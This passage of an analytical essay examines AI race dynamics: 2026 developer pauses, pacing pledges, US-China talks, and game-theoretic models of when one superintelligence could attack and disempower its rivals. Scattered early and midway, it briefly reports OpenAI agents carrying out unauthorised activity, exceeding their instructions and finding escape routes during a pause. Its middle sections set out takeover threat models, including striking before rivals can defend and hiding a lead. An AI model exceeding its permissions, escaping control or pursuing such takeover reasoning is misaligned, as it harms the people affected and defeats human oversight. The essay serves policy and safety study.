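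This is still evidence against the simplest picture of a race, in which a developer with close rivals cuts every precaution that slows it down. OpenAI did not make its pauses conditional on anyone else pausing. The 2013 model does not capture this behaviour because its only accident comes at the end, when the winner switches on its AI. Real developers have smaller accidents along the way, and after any of these a company can decide that the danger is high enough to justify slowing down whatever its rivals do.

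Those smaller accidents also harm the developer directly. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In this respect, a breach is more like the private setback in the race experiments than a disaster for everyone. Companies that slow down after a breach may not do so for a danger that hasn't hurt them yet.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of foresight, because the company acted on its own tests. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and customers might have objected to it even if it endangered nobody else.

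The pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days, and the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. The company could restart quickly both times, so it lost fairly little by stopping. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Tools like this make short pauses easier, but a pause of many months while a competitor overtook the company would be a better test of restraint.

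### Promises to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports both replies.

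None of these promises sets a speed for AI development. Altman's pledge concerns evaluators, and Musk's three words commit him to nothing. Evaluators could still make an agreement on speed possible later by exposing sprints sooner, since pacing is harder to sustain the longer a company can hide one. They would have to report how quickly a company's capabilities were growing as well as whether its safeguards worked. The METR and Redwood review shows another limit, since a rival learns little from a repair that the reviewers have not checked.

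The White House then produced its own agreement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight that has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies will "self-police" AI development, as an Associated Press (2026) headline put it. An auditor might catch a company that neglects its own rules, but under the accord each company can still develop AI as fast as it likes.

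In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to keep humans in control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, cited the essay when she called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Washington and Beijing

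The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI safety in 2026 without agreeing to compete any less. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. Before Trump's next trip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents.

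After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA noted that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries also need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations while formally making the decisions themselves.

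The understanding covers military uses of AI and does not limit how fast either country develops it. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

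Bessent also thought that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If he is right, fear of China is a weaker reason to hurry than he suggests, because the United States has time to take precautions and China has little reason to gamble.

An official could reply that chips are only one part of an AI system, and that a lead of several years in chips might mean a much smaller lead in finished models. Chip restrictions might even support a slower pace, by giving the United States a lead that it could use to work on safety. But a lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses it that way. Anthropic has promised to do so in some circumstances, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the United States would not.

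### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think that talk of an AI race has helped create the rivalry it describes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making careful debate and cooperation harder and persuading others that they had to join in. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race might help bring it about.

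The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival will be cautious at 60%, and a series of speeches lowers that estimate to 40%. In the earlier example, the developer needed 50% to stay cautious itself, so it speeds up. Its rival notices and speeds up too, and both now have good evidence that the speeches were right. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had a similar effect on the United States.

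Anthropic's change of policy fits this account fairly well, because the company gave up an unconditional promise over a situation it expected but had not yet seen. The critique explains less about the rivalry between firms in general, because they compete for customers and investors regardless of what people call it or whether politicians talk about China.

It is harder to say how much talk of a race matters between states. Chip restrictions have real effects, but they came after years of such talk, so their existence doesn't show which caused which. Officials may also cite China mainly to argue against regulation at home. One test would be whether American officials still objected if China offered limits that outsiders could verify. Xi did call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety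 Coordination* (2026), but that call is too vague to be such a test.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

Sceptics of pacing suspect the motives of the companies that propose it, because a firm near the front might welcome rules that keep everyone in place, especially if newcomers could not afford to follow them. Amodei had faced this charge before his September essay. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha describes it as a familiar response to his writing and rejects it because Amodei seems sincere and takes opposing arguments seriously.

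His proposal can be sincere and still protect his company, so it helps to ask which firms would lose from the slowdown. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader gives up its lead before the follower gives up anything, so pacing favours whichever established firm is behind. However, the model has only two firms and doesn't allow others to enter the market.

A rule that applies only to the most capable models need not keep newcomers out. In that model of competition, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a small firm far below the safety threshold could develop AI as fast as it can without adding to the danger. The cost of complying is a greater obstacle. A company with billions in revenue can pay for resident evaluators and for monitoring that adds 20% to some of its computing needs, but a small one might not survive the same requirements. Anthropic says in its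 policy that any rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

An agreement between the leading companies to delay their products would deserve more suspicion than a law that applied to all of them, because customers would find it hard to tell whether the companies were preventing a disaster or protecting their profits.

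## When could one power overpower all the others?

A company that leads in AI can take its rivals' customers, but it can't permanently disable its rivals. A superintelligence with the same lead might be able to disable them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who consider competition among power-seeking AI systems, argue that the outcome depends on how long the lead lasts relative to the time an attack takes.

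### A race between attack and defence

Their lag–attack–defence model has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- takeoff time, from the moment an AI exists until it is acting on its own goals and can attack or defend
- lag time, which is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff
- attack time, which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

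An attack permanently disempowers its target unless the target has finished its defence. The leader therefore prevails if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack time < lag time + defence time.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader strikes 100 units after its takeoff ends, one unit before the follower would have been safe. If both AIs had fewer resources, so that attacks and defences took 50% longer but the lag stayed the same, the leader would strike after 150 units. The follower would already be safe after 126, so both would survive.

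The shortage helps the follower because an attack takes longer than a defence, so the same percentage slowdown adds more days to the attack. In this example, any slowdown of more than 2% is enough to make the follower safe before the leader can strike. Speeding up both attack and defence helps the leader. If both became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at 51 days, the leader would strike on day 10 and the follower would not be safe until day 56.

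Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting AIs' access to resources for this reason, but they assume that a shortage would not lengthen the lag. If it also lengthened the lag by half, to 76.5 days, the leader would win again, by 150 days to 151.5.

The two AIs' takeoff times also cancel out only if they are equal. A follower that copies the leader's methods might develop faster. In the original example, it would survive if its takeoff were more than a day shorter than the leader's.

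Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so the paper also shows how to use the model with probabilities. In its illustration, someone expects a lag of months, attacks that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks. This person puts the chance that either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack at 92%. The leader wins in all those cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader can also win when the attack is longer than either the lag or the defence alone but shorter than the two combined, as in the example of 100, 51 and 50.

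### When is an attack worth the risk?

So far the leader has attacked automatically. In another version of the model, it first compares what it could gain with what it could lose. Suppose that victory is worth V to the leader, a failed attack is worth F and leaving the follower alone is worth N. If the leader puts its chance of victory at p, it attacks when

pV + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(V − F).

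The table shows the chance of victory the leader needs if V is 100 and N is 60.

| Value of a failed attack | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 60, the same as not attacking | Any chance at all |
| 50 | More than 20% |
| 0 | More than 60% |
| −300 | More than 90% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace, and peace to be worth somewhat more than a failed attack. They therefore predict that a leader will usually attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of a valuable trading partner. The follower's choice is easier because defeat is permanent, so it will defend itself even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time.

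Nuclear retaliation is already one heavy penalty for attempted conquest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed. For example, a state can protect its command systems from cyberattack by keeping them disconnected from outside networks. IAPS also thinks that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond. An unexpected breakthrough could remove that warning, though IAPS considers this unlikely because AI progress has been fairly steady.

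This deterrent protects states better than it protects companies or AI systems. A company has no warheads, so it depends on a government being willing to treat an attack on the company as an attack on the country.

### What if the laggard strikes first?

The follower could also attack instead of defending. Because it starts later, its attack succeeds only if

attack time + lag time < defence time.

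Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 10 days behind the leader. The follower can strike on day 30, before the leader's defence is ready on day 50, but the leader could have struck on day 20. Whenever the follower can win, the leader can win sooner, so the follower can win only if the leader holds back.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the follower will rarely attack, because it risks being hit first. This conclusion is reasonable if the follower doesn't know how long attacks and defences take. But if it knew that the times were 20, 50 and 10 days, defending would not save it either, because its defence would come 40 days too late. It would then lose nothing by attacking, and a leader that understood this would have another reason to strike early.

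An AI may also be unsure whether it is the leader. Suppose an attack takes five months to prepare and a defence takes four, and one AI is six months ahead. If it knows that it is ahead, it can be certain of winning. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is six months behind, its confidence of winning falls to 50%, which is too low for an AI that needs 60% confidence to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* favours openness, but the firms it describes can cooperate in response to what they see. The lag–attack–defence model rules out deals, so an AI can use information about a rival only to choose its target.

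### The model's eight assumptions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the simplest version of their model. They relax the first four in the table and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader attacks and the follower defends | The follower can win by attacking, but only if the leader holds back |
| Both act automatically | The leader may hold back if failure is costly |
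| Both know which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to defeat every rival |
| An attack succeeds completely or fails | Relative strength matters as well as timing |
| There is only one round | A failed attacker can try again, and its victim can retaliate |
| Neither sees what the other has chosen | A follower that sees an attack coming can give priority to its defence |
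| Bargaining is impossible | A deal can make peace worth more than an attack |

The argument depends most on the assumption that an attack either succeeds completely or fails completely. That is truer of guessing a password than of fighting a war. Many people think of computer security in a similar way, as Gaynor complains in *The worst truism in information security*, which rejects the idea that a single flaw makes a system insecure. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, for example, succeeded but fell far short of permanent control of the company.

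Economists usually treat victory as a matter of probability. In one common formula, a side with strength a beats a side with strength b with probability aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ), where m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. A side twice as strong as its rival wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 89% of the time if m is 3.

With a formula like this, the speed of takeoff matters again. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which most of its improvement comes from its own work, and three more months to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, but its rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. For those three months, the leader is vastly stronger than its rival. In the simple model, this lead counts the same as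 any other six-month lead.

Allowing for more than one round could help either side. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* argues that if several groups hold a decisive advantage at different times, at least one of them will probably use it. If there were a 5% chance each month that some power would use such an advantage, the chance of this happening within a year would be 46%. But a power that survives the first attack has more time to build its defences and find allies.

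Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption about bargaining with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational parties may fight if they have reason to hide their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between AIs. A follower that made concessions to the leader in exchange for peace would have no protection if the leader accepted them and attacked anyway.

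They accept, however, that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. In the earlier example where a failed attack is worth 0, a trade deal that raised the value of peace from 60 to 90 would raise the chance of victory the leader needs to justify attacking from 60% to 90%. So the model can produce peace without perfectly enforceable treaties if the leader expects to keep gaining from its rival's existence.

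### More investment can favour either side

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks would probably take less time than defences, because cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when neither side invests much. They acknowledge that defenders may gain the advantage when both sides invest more.

This second finding comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, who model a search for software flaws. A defender's system has N flaws. The attacker looks for flaws to exploit and the defender looks for flaws to fix, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random until none are left. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number that the attacker can use is

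A × (N − D)/N.

The first column of results in the table applies this formula to a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column makes the same assumptions, except that the defender fixes only half the flaws it finds.

| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
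| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker fewer and fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A small army leaves gaps along its border that an attacker can break through, and a large enough army closes them. Germany's plan for invading France in 1940 depended on such a gap. The French had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

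This pattern matters for superintelligences because they might be able to put enormous effort into both attack and defence. If so, today's thinly defended systems would be a poor guide to conflicts between them. The pattern also complicates the proposal to limit AIs' resources. Cutting each side's effort from 8 to 5 would raise the number of usable flaws from 1.6 to 2.5, although cutting it from 5 to 1 would lower the number to 0.9.

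It is hard to tell where real software is on this curve. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported that attackers and defenders had found the same flaws only 9% of the time in young software and 0.8% of the time in mature products. In the random model, so little overlap would mean that defenders had found only a small fraction of the flaws, and that more searching by both sides would help attackers. But these figures long predate current AI tools. If both sides start to use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. If equal effort always found identical flaws, the attacker would gain nothing at any level of investment.

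The last column of the table suggests a harder problem, because defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* describes an update on the Glasswing security project in which Anthropic conceded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. If defenders can fix only half of the flaws they find, they never gain the advantage.

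Countries may also choose not to fix software flaws. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models countries that can either report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret and use it against others. In the model, at least one country has a reason to keep the flaw secret, even though this leaves its own systems exposed. Healey (2021) argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers in cyberspace have had the overall advantage for decades.

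With missiles, more get through as both sides build more missiles and interceptors. Suppose each side fires one interceptor at every incoming missile and 80% of them hit. If each side has 10 missiles, 2 get through, and if each has 1,000, 200 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could stop the rest by building more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. This advantage for attackers can protect the weaker power, since a would-be conqueror with a lead in AI still has to worry about the few nuclear missiles it fails to stop.

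### When six months is a long time

The lag in the model is a length of time, but how much an AI can do with a lead depends on how fast capabilities are growing. The table shows how much more capable the leading AI is with a six-month lead if the capabilities of both AIs double at a steady rate.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with the follower's | Lead needed to be four times as capable |
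|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 12 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 months |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could take over the world even if AI progress had no sudden jumps. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but be 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should give as much power as a 30-year lead did then. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that a single project would get such an advantage.

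The ratio of a leader's capability to a follower's can also increase if an AI or an economy grows faster as it gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant this way without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with a formula in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size.

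Suppose that two countries which do not trade start with 60% and 40% of the world's output. By the time the larger one has doubled in size, the smaller one has grown by only half, and the larger one's share is 67%. When the larger one is ten times its original size, its share is 86%, and at a hundred times it is 98%. All this time, the smaller country reaches each size exactly as long after the larger one as it did at the start. (No real economy could follow this formula indefinitely, because it predicts infinite output on a particular date.)

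Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

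A bloc might hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 51 equal partners could leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He is also tentative about whether growth will accelerate, and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed it up significantly.

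### Why leads shrink

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he made a mistake in his earlier argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two rivals to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

That comparison assumes that each rival keeps all its discoveries to itself. If most discoveries are public, followers are less far behind in time. Suppose a follower is 60 ideas behind and gains 10 a month, which puts it six months behind. If published research raises its pace to 100 ideas a month, it is only 1.2 months behind, even if the leader's private advantage has doubled to 120 ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that his argument came close to supporting the opposite view, although he still thought a decisive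 advantage was probably more likely with AI than in the past.

A shorter lag does not save the follower if attacks speed up just as much. In the example with times of 100, 50 and 51 days, making everything ten times as fast gives 10, 5 and 5.1 days, and the leader still wins narrowly. But if the lag falls to a twentieth while attacks and defences become only ten times as fast, the follower survives. So the leader's prospects depend on whether AI speeds up fighting more than it speeds up imitation.

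Davidson considers imitation the most convincing objection to his own argument. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. When OpenAI announced that its o1 model performed better with more computing power for each question, similar systems became much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and take apart the chips and robots they buy. To prevent this, a government would have to block many of its own companies' profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so Davidson expects other countries would build many of the machines that American AI designed.

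A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that full automation would remove most leaks, because people who didn't know a company's secrets couldn't sell them. The commenter also thinks it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking. The escape routes that OpenAI's own agents found during the company's second pause in 2026 make this look optimistic.

Diminishing returns can also shrink a leader's relative advantage. If capability grows by a steady 10 points a month, a leader with 100 points and a six-month lead is 2.5 times as capable as its follower. When the leader reaches 600 points, it is only 1.1 times as capable. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects several powers for similar reasons, including the limited benefits of extra intelligence and the physical difficulty of expanding hardware.

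### How far behind were followers in 2026?

Researchers have fairly carefully measured one gap between leaders and followers, the gap between closed and open-weight AI models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, while developers of closed models keep theirs private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is no sign that the followers were catching up.

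The gap between open-weight and closed models was larger in cybersecurity, which may matter more for conquest. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the private tests behind this estimate may make open models look worse than they are, because some companies that host the models run them badly.

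A lag in months can also misrepresent the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of model intelligence, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60. Trailing models may still be good enough for most purposes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest open models as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

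In the model, lags this long could decide whether an attack succeeds. If an attack took six months and a defence took one, the leader would have to be more than five months ahead to win. The follower would be safe with an average lag of four months, but not with the lag in cybersecurity.

This comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between powers. Several companies make the most capable closed models, and the second-best company may be much less than four months behind the first. But the gap could also be larger than it appears, because the comparison covers only released models. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can have a more capable model than the public can test, and a developer that planned to use its lead would have good reason to hide it.

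### Does adding rivals shorten the lag?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that having more developers would narrow the gaps between them. Suppose that developers begin takeoff at random times over two years, that an attack takes six months and that a defence takes one month. The leader then needs to be more than five months ahead of its nearest rival.

| Number of developers | Average lead over the nearest rival | Chance that the leader can defeat everyone |
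|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 63% |
| 5 | 4 months | 31% |
| 10 | 2.2 months | 10% |

The table assumes that attacking nine rivals takes no longer than attacking one. If the leader has to divide its resources among them, each attack takes longer and the leader's chances are lower than the table shows. Rivals also offer less protection when they share weaknesses. If the leader has an independent 80% chance of getting past each of five rivals' defences, it has a 33% chance of getting past them all, but if they all rely on the same software, the chance could be as high as 80%. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour a variety of AIs with different weaknesses.

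But real developers do not start at random times. A newcomer shortens the lag only if it gets closer to the leader than the current runner-up, so ten more companies that copied published models a year late would not shorten it. A merger between two followers might shorten it more than several newcomers would, even though it would reduce the number of rivals. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would be easy to form, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

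Extra rivals are also much less useful if an attack takes less time than a defence. The leader can then win even if its rivals don't lag behind it, so a close runner-up is as vulnerable as a distant one. The rivals have to rely on being hard to attack all at once, or on being able to punish a failed attack.

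## Does having several powers prevent war or provoke it?

A power that nobody can conquer may still end up in a war. Scholars of international relations have long debated what number of great powers is safest. Their debate was about states, but much of it concerns attention, alliances and mistakes, which would also matter among superintelligences.

### Two powers or many?

Deutsch and Singer expected more powers to bring more stability, partly because governments have limited attention. If there are n equal powers, each can give any one of the others an average of 1/(n − 1) of its attention. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a quarrel can escalate to war only if it gets some minimum share of a government's attention, and that adding powers leaves more quarrels below that minimum.

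The argument depends heavily on that minimum. Suppose there is no minimum, two powers with nobody else to watch have a 2% chance of war each year, and the chance for any pair is proportional to the attention they can spare for each other.

| Equal powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Yearly chance of war for one pair | Yearly chance of a war somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
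| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 17% | 0.33% | 6.8% |

Adding powers makes war between any given pair less likely, but it creates so many more pairs that a war somewhere becomes more likely. That war might be smaller, since it would involve a smaller part of the world. The result can reverse if a quarrel needs a minimum amount of attention to escalate. If that minimum were a fifth of a government's attention, seven equal powers would be enough to rule out war, because each would divide its attention among six rivals. But an AI that can run another copy of itself to watch each rival may never be short of attention, and then extra powers would only add more pairs that could go to war.

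Deutsch and Singer also thought that shifting alliances keep quarrels from turning into lasting hostility. Two powers that disagree about a border may need each other's help against a third, so each has reason not to treat the other as a permanent enemy.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with many. When there are two, each knows its main opponent, and neither depends much on allies, because no ally is large enough to change the balance. When there are many, the result of a war depends on who joins it, which is hard to predict. If every other power can join either side or stay out, a war between two powers has 27 possible line-ups in a world of five powers and 729 in a world of eight.

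A state with allies can also err by following one into war or by relying on others to stop an aggressor. In 1914, Germany felt that it could not let Austria-Hungary fall and followed it into a war. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Hitler. Waltz conceded that two rivals tend to overreact, since each treats any gain by the other as its own loss. He considered overreaction a smaller evil than miscalculation because it leads to wasted money and limited wars.

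William Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a world with a single dominant power is stable. He wrote that the American lead after the Cold War was so large that no state could hope to challenge it, and there was little doubt about who would win a war. Nuno Monteiro (2011) replied in *Unrest Assured* that dominance prevents wars between great powers only because there is just one great power. It also leaves weaker states without a protector, so a state in conflict with the dominant power has reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has reason to attack before that state gets them. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

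### What history can and cannot settle

Wars between great powers are rare, so the historical record is a weak test of these theories. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) compared the distribution of power with the amount of war from 1820 to 1965. More equal power was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but with more war in the twentieth. If the relationship can reverse from one century to the next, extending either pattern to superintelligences is risky.

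The two-power world is harder still to judge, because it has occurred only once in modern times, roughly from 1945 to 1991. If the annual risk of war between the United States and the Soviet Union had been 2%, they would have had about a 40% chance of getting through those 46 years without one. And if China counts as a great power, the period did include a great-power war, because China fought the United States in Korea.

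Nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as the two-power world, so it's hard to say which kept the peace. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* treats the Cold War as evidence that parity is safer. It argues that nuclear weapons were used only when one country had them, and that the superpowers built a system of controls once they were evenly matched. On this view, China being only about seven months behind the United States in AI is good news, because any global rules need the support of both.

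The Cuban missile crisis fits this argument badly. In 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the crisis ended without a war. Presumably the damage that even the weaker side could do restrained them both. Fearon develops this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

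Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, and serious conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. In a nuclear crisis, each side in effect bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, so the side that cares more can outbid one with more tanks. If so, the number of great powers and their relative size would matter less to the outcome than how badly each wants the thing in dispute.

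### Why rational powers fight at all

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to war. Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 5 from fighting, whoever won. A can expect 60 − 5 = 55 from a war and B can expect 40 − 5 = 35. Any division that gives A between 55 and 65 is better for both than fighting. Such a range always exists if the sides agree on the odds and can divide the prize, and its width equals their combined losses from fighting.

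The two sides may disagree about their odds of winning. Suppose B has secretly broken into the computers that control A's forces and knows that its own chance of winning is 60%. A doesn't know about the break-in and still thinks its own chance is 60%. Each insists on at least 55% of what is in dispute, and because those demands add up to 110%, no deal can satisfy both. B could correct A's mistake by revealing the break-in, but A would then fix the vulnerability and B would lose its advantage.

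AI could make states more likely to misjudge their relative strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that planes and missiles are easy to count, but even AI developers measure their systems' capabilities badly. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's AI had already compromised its systems, and both sides could be confident of winning.

Fearon's other main explanation is that two sides may fight even when both know the odds exactly, because one of them cannot bind itself to keep a deal.

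### A promise that the stronger side would break

Suppose again that A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but that B is growing, so A's chance will soon fall to 0.3. The disputed territory will produce income worth 10 before the shift and 90 after it. A war would give the winner all the remaining income and would cost each side 5 whenever it took place.

If A attacks today, it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55. To prevent this, B offers A 60% of the income forever, which would be worth 60 to A. Both sides would do better than in a war. But after the shift, keeping this promise would leave B with only 36 of the remaining 90, while B could expect 0.7 × 90 − 5 = 58 from a war. A knows today that B would then demand new terms.

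Before the shift, B can hand over all 10 of the income. After the shift, B would give up at most 0.3 × 90 + 5 = 32 to avoid a war. The best credible offer is therefore worth 42 to A, less than the 55 it expects from fighting. A attacks because B is getting stronger, even though A knows the odds exactly and has no other grievance against B.

More generally, no credible offer can stop A from going to war if the two sides' losses from fighting would add up to less than 23. If each side would lose 12, an immediate war would be worth 48 to A and the best credible offer would be worth 49, so peace would be possible.

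The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If B rose slowly enough for 40 of the 100 to arrive beforehand, B could offer 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 5 = 63, more than A expects from a war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several seemingly different causes of war, including attacks on a rising rival and disputes over assets that would make their owner stronger.

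A third power can make war less likely or more likely. If it would reliably help A later, so that A's chance fell only to 0.5, B's best offer would rise to 60 and A would not need to attack. A third power that would seize another 10 from each side after they had exhausted themselves might also keep the peace, because the combined losses from war would be 30 and a deal would again be possible. But a third power that might join B could worsen A's prospects and give A more reason to strike first. The number of powers alone therefore doesn't determine whether this kind of war happens.

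### A rival close to superintelligence

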